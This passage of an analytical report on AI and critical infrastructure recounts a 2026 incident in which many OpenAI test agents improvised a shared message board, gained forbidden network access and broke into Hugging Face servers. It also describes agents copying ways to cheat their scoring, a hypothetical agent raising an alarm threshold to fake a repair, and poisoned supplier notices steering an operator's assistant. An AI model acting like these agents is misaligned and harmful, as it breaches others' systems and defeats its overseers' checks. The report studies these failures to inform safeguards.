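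This looks like the copying in Vaid's experiments, but the evidence is weaker. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most 6% of them were on the board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The 90% figure therefore describes a group self-selected for misbehaviour.

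There is stronger evidence that the group could do things a single agent could not. Some agents gave up their own chance of completing a task so that others could learn how the scoring worked, which an agent running alone would have had no reason to do. METR judged that even very long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have reached the same milestones alone, though it could not tell how much of the coordination was useful and how much was distraction.

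METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of the investigation and could redact non-public information. They had so much material that they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. They found no sign that it had misled them, but were not confident they would have noticed. OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the incident were outside the scope, so the evidence on both comes mainly from OpenAI.

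### Number, network reach and monitoring

An internal research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, powered about 95% of the agents in the attack. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its customers' versions have, to measure what the models could do without them. That is a reasonable way to run such a test, but it leaves containment and monitoring as the only protections against harm.

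OpenAI's other choices weakened both. The company ran a very large number of agents at once, some of them for days, and the agents that spent the most effort on their tasks were the main participants in the attack. All the agents used the same internal service, so one weakness there exposed everything connected to it, which was another common-mode failure. OpenAI also had software that reads agents' reasoning for signs of misconduct. It used this software on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on this test. OpenAI later estimated that the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

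Staff had several earlier chances to stop the tests. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the shared service and it stopped working. OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the tests on 7 July. OpenAI said that the leaders who handled the outage did not understand the significance of the message board.

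OpenAI has since made it compulsory to monitor agents' reasoning in tests where models at this level can use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must now also pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, which reverses the default that applied on 27 June.

### The damage

OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level control of a connected group of machines, and took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. They also misused a system belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and an account at another service. Between 13 and 19 July, agents broke into OpenAI's own research systems as well. OpenAI's customers lost no data or service.

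Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, using AI to sort through its security records. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) counts more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. The company cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after a separate alarm about its own systems.

No essential service is known to have failed as a result. The agents were looking for information about a test, but an intruder who wanted to do damage might have used similar access to tamper with files that many organisations download.

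### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of misleading the public and knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta argues that this could put critical infrastructure at risk and is therefore a public nuisance under state law. The state wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from those practices.

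OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. The first point is partly true, since METR notes that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards. But the problem was also easier to foresee if the whole industry knew about it.

Foreseeability is central to the case. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. OpenAI's technical report calls it an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, unusual persistence and the influence of other agents. The exact route was hard to predict because the agents used previously unknown flaws. But after 27 June, OpenAI's responders knew that agents were communicating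 and moving through a network where they did not belong. That knowledge supports the state's argument about the decision to carry on, however a court rules on the nuisance claim.

### From test tasks to infrastructure

The conditions that let agents copy each other's methods also exist outside laboratories. Suppose a utility uses agents for maintenance requests, and a broken sensor keeps raising an alarm that no proper repair can clear. Instead of honestly reporting the sensor, an agent might raise the alarm's threshold, and the software would mark the job as done. Every agent that later searched the records for similar jobs would find a method that worked and appeared to be approved. Limiting what each tool may do would reduce the damage, but the method could still spread among agents that all had permission to change thresholds.

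The outage of 4 July is even more directly relevant. Any service that thousands of agents share can fail under their traffic, and to its operator the failure looks much like an attack.

Other features of the evidence apply less well to infrastructure. All of Vaid's agents worked on programming problems, and nearly all of those problems were impossible to solve as specified, whereas most maintenance jobs can be done. OpenAI's agents were performing a hacking test, so they had the skill and a reason to look for weaknesses. A water company is unlikely to run 20,000 agents, although a cloud provider or a vendor serving many utilities might. A utility can also often check an agent's work against a physical measurement. This is close to Vaid's advice that a system should accept work only after it passes tests the agents can't see.

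OpenAI found that ordinary safeguards, namely the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the hacking test more than 100-fold. But running large numbers of agents can cancel much of that benefit. If one agent in 100 misbehaved without the safeguards, a 100-fold reduction would leave one in 10,000. Among 20,000 independent agents, there would still be an 86% chance that at least one misbehaved. If other agents can see what it did, one case may be enough for the behaviour to spread.

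OpenAI's new rule of pausing first is also harder to apply in infrastructure. A developer that stops a test loses time and money, but stopping agents that run a service may interrupt the service unless the operator has a working fallback.

A better experiment would use a realistic simulation of a utility or cloud service, with normal safeguards switched on and only a small share of impossible jobs. Researchers would randomly assign the same jobs to agents working in isolation, agents with a shared record, and agents with a shared record from which the system deletes rejected work. Comparing the isolated agents with those that share a record would separate the effect of running many agents from the effect of agents copying one another, which nobody can do for the July incident. Researchers would measure missed alarms and interrupted service as well as broken rules. The experiment would also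 have to be large, because it takes about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one example of something that happens once in 10,000 runs.

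## Finding out how utilities use AI: interviews in Australia and reporting in New York

An experiment on a simulated utility would have to be based on how real utilities use AI, which few people know. In many organisations, employees or software vendors brought in a frontier model without any manager deciding to adopt it. There seems to be no reliable public count of how many infrastructure operators use frontier AI, or what they use it for. The best substitutes are a set of interviews in Australia and, since September 2026, a reporting rule in New York.

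### What Australian managers said about shadow AI

In *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first field study of shadow AI in critical infrastructure. They work at CSIRO, and AISI funded the research. Between December 2025 and April 2026, they interviewed 32 people from 27 Australian organisations (ten in energy, ten in water and sewerage, and seven in communications). Most interviewees were executives, senior managers or heads of digital and AI work.

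At 26 of the 27 organisations, interviewees said that staff commonly used AI tools without approval. One interviewee guessed that "close to 80 or 90% of people" at a single organisation did so. Staff mostly used ChatGPT and similar tools to draft reports and emails, summarise regulations, look through spreadsheets and write code. The users included operational staff and IT administrators with wide access to company systems. One interviewee admitted to preparing a technical report with an unapproved tool.

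Most of these people were trying to get their work done faster, and the approved alternative was often late or missing. Some utilities plan in five-year cycles, and those whose regulators work in four-year cycles can miss a new technology if nobody budgeted for it early. Slow planning suits pipes and cables that last for decades, but an employee can start using a free chatbot in a minute.

No interviewee reported unapproved agents, unapproved AI in safety-critical work, or a major incident. This is weaker evidence than the reports that shadow AI is common, because managers have little reason to invent widespread rule-breaking in their own organisations but may not know about all the AI their staff use. At one organisation, staff had built their own systems for searching documents with a model, and managers found out only when the builders wanted to share them.

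The sample is also too small to rule out rare events. Even if it had been random and the interviewees had known everything, finding no major incident at 27 organisations would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true share of up to

$$1 - 0.05^{1/27} \approx 10.5\%$$

The researchers recruited participants through professional networks in one country with strict infrastructure laws, and did not cover hospitals or banks. Senior staff may know little about what happens at a remote depot. The interviews ended in April 2026, and agents have become more capable since, so the finding about agents will probably go out of date first.

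### Three ways to lose control

Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues describe a gradual process they call "assurance erosion", in which an organisation still appears to comply with its security rules but can no longer prove that it does. They identify three mechanisms.

In a boundary bypass, data leave the systems the organisation controls. Interviewees described staff uploading engineering drawings, spreadsheets and regulatory submissions to public chatbots. One organisation's data-loss software, which checks for sensitive files leaving the network, raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. Another organisation found that staff had breached privacy by sharing code that contained personal information.

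Several interviewees played down such cases because no customer data had leaked, which is a poor test for a utility. A drawing of a pumping station contains no personal details, but it is the kind of information that Frenos had to give its models before they could plan an attack. An attacker would still have to break into the employee's account or the AI company to get the uploaded drawing, but the utility can no longer protect it and may not know that a copy exists.

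The second mechanism, unassessed capability expansion, needs no action by staff. A vendor adds AI to software that the organisation approved years earlier, so the security team's assessment no longer covers the product in use. Interviewees complained that references to new AI features were "embedded in small text" and that suppliers changed the underlying model without saying which one they were using.

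Such a feature can reveal sensitive information without breaking any access rule. One interviewee gave the example of AI analysis that showed an employee what a colleague earned. Organisations often let staff open far more files than anyone would read, and an AI tool can read all of them and combine what it finds. At a utility, such a tool could compile a list of the network's weak points from hundreds of individually harmless maintenance reports.

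The third mechanism is a loss of observability, meaning that the organisation lacks the records to work out later what an AI tool did. Interviewees described administrators who "can install anything" and set up AI tools without asking for approval. These tools may have access to internal data but leave no audit trail. Ordinary chatbot use has a similar effect, because staff rarely record which parts of a document a model wrote.

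The study contains no case in which missing records hampered an investigation, but one could easily occur. An engineer might ask a chatbot on a phone to shorten a valve inspection procedure, and the chatbot might drop a step. If the valve failed a year later, investigators would find the short version in the files under the engineer's name and would probably blame the engineer. Other utilities whose staff had asked the same model for the same thing would get no warning.

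### Blocking tools and offering approved ones

The only organisation that reported no shadow AI had blocked unapproved tools soon after ChatGPT became popular. Its staff may have complied, or they may have switched to their own phones, where their employer could not see what they used. Interviewees at other organisations expected a ban to cause this switch, and one pointed out that anybody can photograph a screen. Blocking stops some shadow AI but also removes much of the evidence of it, so a manager's report that a block worked is hard to interpret.

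Few organisations had tried a complete ban. Every organisation blocked the Chinese company DeepSeek's tools, following government advice. For other AI services, many preferred to monitor use and talk to the people who used them. Some showed a warning about sensitive data when an employee opened a public chatbot. Many trained staff in handling data, but the training rarely mentioned shadow AI.

The most common remedy was to provide an approved tool, usually Microsoft Copilot, and several organisations restricted public chatbots only after doing so. Interviewees thought this reduced shadow AI, but staff kept using other tools out of habit or because the approved one could not do what they wanted. The study did not measure shadow AI use before and after, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

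Offering an approved tool still looks like the better policy. The organisation gets a contract and some records, and employees have less reason to hide their use of AI. But it also raises the risk of common-mode failure, because many operators come to rely on the same supplier.

### New York's reporting rule

On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, ordered electric, gas and water companies to disclose how they use AI. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, each company had 60 days to file a complete inventory of its AI uses and its AI policies and procedures. The commission will compare those policies with commonly accepted governance frameworks. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that companies must report twice a year and state the type of model they use,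 such as traditional machine learning or generative AI. It describes the rule as one of the first of its kind in the United States.

The commission's reasons included hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), cyberattacks, privacy and "functional brittleness". It warned that these could affect the safety and reliability of critical infrastructure. Its chair, Rory Christian, acknowledged that some uses of AI had already benefited New Yorkers.

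Some of those uses were public before the order. Con Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI in customer service, inspections and mapping, and to find equipment problems before they affect customers. National Grid uses a system called GridCARE to free up capacity for customers that need a lot of electricity. The New York Power Authority has used AI to analyse drone data so that it can manage vegetation better. Utilities in the state also use AI to predict outages and electricity demand.

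Much of this is prediction and image analysis, which utilities can do with specialised models. The commission's definition of AI covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, so companies' lists will be long and will include old demand-forecasting systems alongside new general-purpose assistants. Requiring companies to name the type of model should help the commission tell them apart.

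The rule's main strength is that it is compulsory, unlike the federal guidance from CISA and its partners. Each utility now has to ask every department what AI it uses. But a utility can report only what it knows about, and the Australian interviews suggest that many managers know shadow AI exists but don't know the details. A vendor could also switch on an AI feature the day after a filing, and the commission might not hear of it for six months.

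The commission could reduce these gaps with fairly little work. Several of the Australian operators already had software that recorded visits to public AI services, and a regulator could ask for the totals. An anonymous staff survey would cover AI use on personal phones, which that software misses. The first New York inventories were due on 16 November 2026, and no public analysis of them appears to exist yet. If the commission publishes them, it will have to leave out some details, because a complete list of a utility's AI systems would help an attacker.

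### Federal assessments without a level of risk

The US federal government tried to assess the risk nationally before it had data on use. An executive order of October 2023 gave nine agencies 90 days to assess how AI could affect the infrastructure sectors they oversee. In *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared the 17 resulting assessments with six basic steps of risk assessment.

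| Step | Assessments that did it fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the method | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Identify potential risks | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Match these measures to the risks | 0 | 7 | 10 |

To evaluate the level of risk, an agency had to measure both the likelihood of harm ($p$) and its size ($c$) in the simple risk formula. None did, and only one of the 17 assessments addressed likelihood at all. Almost all of the assessments still recommended ways to reduce risk, such as testing, backup systems and kill switches. These are sensible precautions, but without knowing the level of risk, an agency cannot tell a water company which one to pay for first.

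GAO accepted potential uses as well as actual ones, so agencies could get a perfect score for identifying uses without knowing how many operators used AI. The agencies identified more than 150 beneficial uses between them. Most told GAO that the technology was changing fast and that they lacked data on uses and risks in their sectors. They also blamed the short deadline. The template that the Department of Homeland Security had given them did not ask for likelihood.

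The department issued a better template in August 2024, but GAO found that it still did not fully address likelihood. The department agreed to fix this and expected to finish by 31 March 2025. By February 2026, according to GAO's follow-up, the expected date had moved to 31 March 2027. Officials explained that the government had paused its existing infrastructure security policy during a wider review. President Trump had also revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, shortly before the second round of assessments was due.

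Operators also lost some outside help in September 2026, when CISA dropped six free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure. An industry representative quoted in Utility Dive's *Santee Cooper turns to AI for forecasting* (2026) blamed severe budget cuts. A visiting assessor might have noticed an unrecorded connection to an AI service, even though the assessments were not specifically about AI.

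### Estimating risk without a count

Better guidance alone would not have given the agencies a value for $p$. To estimate how often AI causes a failure at the utilities that use it, an analyst needs to know how many utilities use it and how many failures it caused. Missing records affect both numbers. The estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{k}{n \times d}$$

where $k$ is the number of failures in a year that investigators attribute to AI, $n$ is the number of utilities using AI, and $d$ is the share of AI-related failures that investigators recognise as such.

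Suppose that investigators attribute five failures to AI in a year. If 500 utilities use AI and investigators recognise every case, the failure rate is 1%. If only 50 use it and investigators recognise a quarter of the cases, the rate is 40%. These figures are invented, but nobody has the data to replace them, and a regulator would treat a 1% risk very differently from a 40% one. Counting the utilities that use AI would narrow the range considerably. If there were 200, the rate would be between 2.5% and 10%, even if investigators became no better at recognising AI's part in a failure.

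Besides a count of users, a regulator needs to know the supplier and version of the model behind each product to work out how many utilities could fail together. Neither Utility Dive nor The News International lists these details among New York's requirements. Some utilities could not provide them anyway. Several of the Australian interviewees did not know when their suppliers changed models, and New York's order applies to utilities, not to the companies that sell them software.

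## AI in control rooms and industrial control systems

To judge the danger, a regulator needs to know what each AI model at a utility is allowed to do, as well as which models the utility uses. A model that can only look up a pump's manual can do far less damage than one that can start the pump.

### Four degrees of authority

An AI system can have roughly four degrees of authority over equipment.

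| What the AI may do | What can go wrong | How fast | Who can still stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search documents | It returns an outdated procedure or misses an important record | Hours to months | Anyone who reviews or carries out the work |
| Recommend an action | An operator follows bad advice | Minutes | The operator, if they check the advice against something else |
| Act after approval | An operator approves a harmful action out of habit | Seconds after approval | The operator beforehand, and automatic protection afterwards |
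| Act alone within limits | The limits are wrong, or many small errors add up | Milliseconds to minutes | Automatic protection, or a supervisor if the process is slow enough |

The times are approximate because they depend on the equipment. A reservoir takes hours to fill, but a fault on a power line can spread before anyone has read the alarm.

In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) propose matching the human role to the task. They would require human approval for decisions with serious consequences, such as how to restore service after a failure. For routine operation and predictive maintenance (spotting worn parts before they break), they accept a system that acts on its own while a person watches and can interrupt. They accept full automation for jobs too fast for people, such as balancing a grid's load within milliseconds, as long as other safeguards keep the result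 safe. In a crisis, they want people to set the goals and limits. They base the scheme on standards and earlier research and do not test it.

Whether an operator must approve an AI system's actions or only supervises them matters most when the operator doesn't respond. If the operator has left the desk, a system that needs approval does nothing, while a supervised system keeps acting. Doing nothing is safer for a planned valve change, but possibly not for a grid that is about to overload.

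Engineers use the term "bounded autonomy" for an AI system that acts alone within limits, but these limits are easy to set badly. For example, if an AI controller can raise a pump's pressure target by up to 2% at a time, ten full increases would raise it by about 22% without breaking the rule. The utility also needs an absolute maximum, and a separate device that doesn't use AI should enforce it. Thapa and colleagues describe a broader version, "bounded deployment", which also restricts what the AI system can connect to and gives operators a way to undo its actions.

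### Search tools in nuclear plants

The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California uses AI at the lowest of these degrees. Its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), agreed in late 2024 to install Neutron Enterprise, a generative AI tool from the start-up Atomic Canyon. The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) reported that the tool ran on eight Nvidia processors at the plant and was meant, for now, only to help workers navigate technical documents. PG&E introduced it in stages during 2025. Maureen Zalawick, a vice-president at the company, called it a "copilot" rather than a "decision-maker", according to eWeek.

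Zalawick later gave an example of the benefit, which Business Insider (2026) reported. Collecting the paperwork needed before repairing a particular valve would typically take staff about 180 days, but with Neutron a team of the same size could do it within 40. This is the owner's estimate for one job, and the time saved is useful only if the tool finds every document that matters. The search results don't show when a record is missing, so a plant would have to repeat some searches by hand to learn how often the tool misses one.

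Other plants have followed quickly. In August 2026, after a six-month pilot, Atomic Canyon offered a related assistant, NIVA, to all American nuclear plants. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) notes that three industry bodies helped develop and validate it. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) reports that NIVA answers questions using regulations and industry guidance, and finds past incidents that resemble a current problem. By October, companies had offered AI tools for nearly all of the country's 94 reactors, and operators had accepted them for most. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), which quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum, adds that the language models in NIVA and a rival product "don't go anywhere near power plant operations".

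Wide adoption still adds some risk. If NIVA's search engine tends to leave out one type of incident report, engineers at dozens of reactors could miss the same warning. An accident is unlikely to follow directly, because every plant has its own reviewers and safety systems, but plants could lose some of the benefit of sharing incident reports, which is to learn from each other's mistakes.

Atomic Canyon planned to pilot a troubleshooting assistant before the end of 2026, which would move NIVA from searching towards recommending. When PG&E first announced the Diablo Canyon project, executives told Utility Dive that the tool could eventually play a more direct part in plant operations. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, now expects people to keep making the operating decisions even in the long term because of regulations and risk, according to 凤凰网's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a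 Chinese summary of the IEEE Spectrum article. A troubleshooting assistant could still influence those decisions, because an engineer who asks it why a pump is vibrating will probably start with the first cause it lists.

Work on automating the reactor itself is separate and at an earlier stage. Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, reports that engineers at Purdue University adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, a first for the United States. This was an experiment, and such control does not require a language model. Larson (2026), in *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*, describes a partnership between Microsoft and the Energy Department that aims to use AI to automate reactor control and reduce licensing paperwork.

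### California's outage assistant

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, has tried an AI tool that gives recommendations. Companies that want to take a power line or generator out of service for maintenance send CAISO a request. Staff have to check each one against the rest of the grid's schedule, because two outages that are harmless separately may overload another line if they happen at the same time. They process hundreds of outages a day, largely by hand.

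The tool, Genie, comes from the software company OATI and consists of several agents. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* explains that one agent picks out important terms in a request and flags discrepancies, others look for similar past outages, and others write nightly summaries. OATI gave the agents separate jobs so that CAISO could check each one's accuracy before combining them. OATI first consulted more than 200 CAISO staff, and by July 2025 operators were testing four agents individually. The models run in OATI's own data centres, which already held CAISO's data.

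*Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, CAISO's account of the pilot (Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan), states that the tool only advises and operators make the final decision. OATI aimed to have Genie working inside CAISO's outage software by December 2025. There appears to be no public report since then on whether it met that target or how accurate the tool was.

The project's first measure of success was whether operators spent less time reviewing outages. Time is easy to measure, but an operator who accepted every suggestion without reading it would score best. CAISO would learn more by also counting the errors that operators and Genie each missed.

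Genie could also be given more control. Energy Central's *California is set to become the first US state to manage power*, which summarizes MIT Technology Review's reporting, says the software might eventually trigger decisions to reroute power in real time. A wrong decision would then take effect on the grid before a person had reviewed it.

### Grid projects in the Genesis Mission

The Energy Department launched its Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up science and engineering with AI. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year, across all fields. The grid projects range from paperwork to live operations, but they are research awards, not systems in service.

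One of the simplest tools helps developers apply to connect a new plant to the grid. Grid operators find that 80% to 90% of these applications are deficient, according to POWER Magazine, and the department is building AI agents to help applicants correct them before submitting. The agents have no control over equipment, so their mistakes would mostly cause delays.

Brookhaven Lab leads a larger project, worth $14.2 million over three years, with partners including Con Edison and National Grid. It aims to build a model that can simulate, in 24 hours, a billion scenarios for adding new loads to the grid. Engineers could check only a tiny sample of the results. If the model wrongly passed one scenario in a million as safe, it would make 1,000 such errors a day. Planners would have time to catch them by using conventional software to rerun the few scenarios they intend to build.

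Arizona State University is leading a team that will build AI to assess stress on the grid, such as from extreme weather, and suggest solutions to operators (KJZZ's *ASU researchers to lead team that wants to build AI* (2026)). According to ASU News' *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research* (2026), grid operators will help develop the tools. *Genesis Mission*, a project list from the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), includes real-time AI for utilities in Alaska. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, also mentions tools that support operators in real time. All of these tools would probably start by making recommendations, although NLR's *Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Power Grid* includes support for control among the possible uses of generative models.

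AI systems that act on their own seem to be most advanced at smaller, newer sites. In Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), chief executive Robert Lee describes some early deployments of AI agents that make decisions, and serious discussion of using them in mining and at battery, solar and wind farms. He names no operators and gives no results, so it is hard to tell how much authority the agents have.

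### Testing on simulators

None of these projects appears to have published a test in which a language model ran a simulated grid or plant, or a count of how often operators caught its mistakes. Simulators do exist, and Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports that two companies are adding AI to those used to train nuclear operators. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides, describes combining a grid assistant called eGridGPT with a digital twin, a software copy of the grid on which engineers can try an action before taking it. The slides also show a tool that ranks alarms by priority and by how soon an operator must act. The planned next step was to fully automate the work of eGridGPT and the digital twin. These products and designs provide no evidence of how well a model would control the equipment.

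A test of the model alone would have it run a simulated power grid through ordinary days and rare emergencies, and compare its results with those of conventional automation. The researchers should count overloaded lines and customers without power, because a model can explain its actions convincingly even when they cause a blackout.

Testing operators together with an assistant is more relevant to the tools in use now. Researchers could have one group of operators work for several weeks with an assistant that is always right, while a second group works without it, and then show every operator one unsafe recommendation. If 90% of the operators new to the assistant and 70% of those who had used it rejected the recommendation, a study would need about 62 operators in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Most control rooms have too few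 operators for this, so several utilities would have to take part.

### How bad advice could reach the grid

Thapa and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical company that runs high-voltage transmission lines. It uses an AI assistant to sort incidents, plan maintenance and advise operators. The assistant draws on manuals, past incident tickets, notes about the grid's layout and supplier notices. An attacker corrupts one of these sources, or a model update, and the assistant then recommends an unsafe but plausible action. The operator is tired of alarms, short of time and missing information, and accepts the advice because it looks like normal procedure.

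A hypothetical example shows how advice can be plausible but unsafe. Two parallel power lines can each carry 900 megawatts. Someone tampers with a supplier's notice, adding an instruction for the operator to switch off one line for inspection after a certain alarm. At night, when each line carries 400 megawatts, one line could carry all 800. But the alarm comes on a hot afternoon, when each line carries 600. Switching one off would put 1,200 megawatts on the other, a third more than it can carry, and automatic protection would probably disconnect that line too.

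In the review's scenario, the damage could then spread as the operator's action puts more stress on neighbouring systems. Other software also reuses the same false information, which makes recovery harder. Several safeguards could interrupt this sequence.

| Safeguard | How it would help | When it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance check | The assistant accepts the notice only if it matches the supplier's signed original | The attacker altered the notice before the supplier signed it |
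| Independent calculation | Conventional software works out the load on the remaining line and warns the operator | It uses wrong or outdated data about the grid |
| Bounded authority | The assistant cannot switch lines or change protection settings itself | The operator carries out the bad advice by hand |
| Human approval | The operator rejects the advice | The operator is rushed, or checks it only against the altered notice |
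| Fallback | Staff reverse the action and run the grid without the assistant | They are out of practice, or other tools still use the false notice |

The independent calculation is probably the most useful of these in the example, because it catches the overload whether the bad advice came from an attacker, a mistake in the manual or the model itself. A computer can do it in seconds, so it adds little to the operator's workload.

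Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it looks. The assistant would show the operator the notice on which it based its advice. CAISO's tool works similarly, using retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents and bases its answer on them. This makes the model less likely to invent something, but if the document is false, the citation makes the false answer more convincing, because an operator who follows the link will find that the notice matches the answer.

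A second problem is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system more than the evidence justifies. The number of unsafe actions that get through in a year is

$$U = N \times e \times (1-d)$$

where $N$ is the number of recommendations, $e$ is the share that are unsafe, and $d$ is the share of unsafe ones that operators catch. Suppose an assistant makes 200 recommendations a day, or 73,000 a year, and one in 1,000 is unsafe. If operators catch 90% of the unsafe ones, about seven a year get through. The supplier then provides a model that is ten times more reliable. Operators see a bad recommendation only once every 50 days instead of every five, and gradually stop checking. If they end up catching none, about seven a year still get through, and the better model has made the grid no safer.

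These figures are invented, and real operators would rarely stop checking altogether, but the example suggests a remedy. A company could occasionally insert a known bad recommendation into the system, with a block on carrying it out, and record how many operators reject it. This would measure $d$ and keep operators in practice.

Time pressure reduces $d$. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that stress and too much information impair people's judgement in a crisis, which is also when an AI system is most likely to meet conditions unlike its training data. The operator and the AI system may therefore both be least reliable at the same time.

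Thapa and colleagues use the scenario to argue that a company should look beyond the model to its suppliers, other software and staffing, which are also involved in the failure.

### The December 2025 guidance

The guidance that CISA and its partner agencies published in December 2025 is the most direct official advice on these decisions. Its four principles are that operators should understand AI and its risks, consider whether they need it in their operational technology, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

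Under the first principle, the agencies ask operators to train staff to check an AI system's output by other means, such as a temperature sensor or their own senses, and to keep up the skills they need to work without it. Under the second, they ask operators to consider first whether an established technology would do the job just as well, and they prefer arrangements that send data out of the control network to the AI system without giving that system a permanent way back in. An attacker who took over the AI system could then read plant data but would have no direct path to the equipment.

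The third principle is that senior managers are responsible and that operators should test AI on separate equipment before using it on the live process. The fourth is that operators should log the AI system's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can tell them from a person's. Operators should also define when the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies are especially cautious about AI that directly influences control, because a problem can grow before an operator notices it.

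They advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, partly because the models can produce false but plausible information. "Safety" here means protecting people and property from physical harm, so the advice leaves room for using a language model to draft reports or schedule routine maintenance.

The agencies' guidance is less clear about an assistant that recommends switching actions. It lists support for operators' decisions as a possible use of AI. But if a rushed operator follows a language model's advice about which line to switch off, the operator has in effect left a safety decision to the model, even though a person pressed the button. A company could resolve this by letting the assistant explain alarms or find procedures, and leaving switching recommendations to conventional software.

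The agencies also warn that false alarms can distract operators and cause unnecessary shutdowns. They advise comparing the number of false alarms with how often real faults occur. Suppose 10 of a company's 1,000 motors are developing a fault, and an AI system detects 90% of the faulty motors but also raises an alarm for 5% of the healthy ones. It will produce nine correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms will be correct. Staff who learn that most alarms are false may start to ignore them, which is the opposite of automation bias but can be just as dangerous.

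### What a small utility can do

The guidance has no separate advice for small utilities, and much of it assumes that an operator has engineers, cybersecurity staff and a test system. A town water company with three employees can't run regular simulated attacks on an AI product or build a separate system to test it on. The named contributors from industry were the oil company BP and five technology and security companies. Unnamed Australian infrastructure organisations also contributed.

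A small utility can take several of the most useful precautions without expertise in AI. It can decline an AI feature when an ordinary timer or pressure switch works, and buy equipment that keeps running without an internet connection. It can also require the vendor, by contract, to report any sign that the AI gives bad advice, though a small customer may struggle to get a large vendor to agree. Staff can practise running the pumps by hand, which also prepares them for a cyberattack.

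Utilities with the same equipment could share the cost of testing, which is harder to do alone. If 100 small utilities with the same controller split the cost of a $200,000 test, each would pay $2,000. A state agency or trade association could arrange this and publish the results. Each utility would still have to check its own settings, since a product that worked on the test system might behave differently with its pumps.

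### The EU's high-risk category

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further than voluntary advice and treats some AI in infrastructure as "high-risk". The category covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Sharma and Pursiainen summarize these as components whose failure could endanger health, safety or property and seriously disrupt the service. The Act's preamble gives water-pressure monitoring systems as an example and excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

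Suppliers of such systems must document them, show that they meet the Act's requirements, such as robustness, monitor them after sale, and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't ban full automation, but it requires a design that lets competent people oversee the system and, where appropriate, includes limits the system cannot override. Under the Act, the people overseeing the system should also be aware of automation bias.

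These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but after a postponement that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, the date for this category is 2 December 2027. The delay matters more for infrastructure than for most software, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already in use before the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. A private power company that installs an AI safety component before that date in 2027 might therefore run it for 15 years without meeting the new requirements. This gives the company a reason to buy early, even though waiting for a compliant product would be more cautious.

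A document search tool like Diablo Canyon's would probably fall outside the definition, because its failure wouldn't normally endanger anyone directly. A switching assistant is harder to classify. Its supplier could argue that a human makes the decision, while a regulator could reply that bad advice during an emergency still endangers people. The regulator's reading seems more sensible, because otherwise a supplier could avoid the duties by adding an approval button that operators press hundreds of times a day.

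### How fast to adopt

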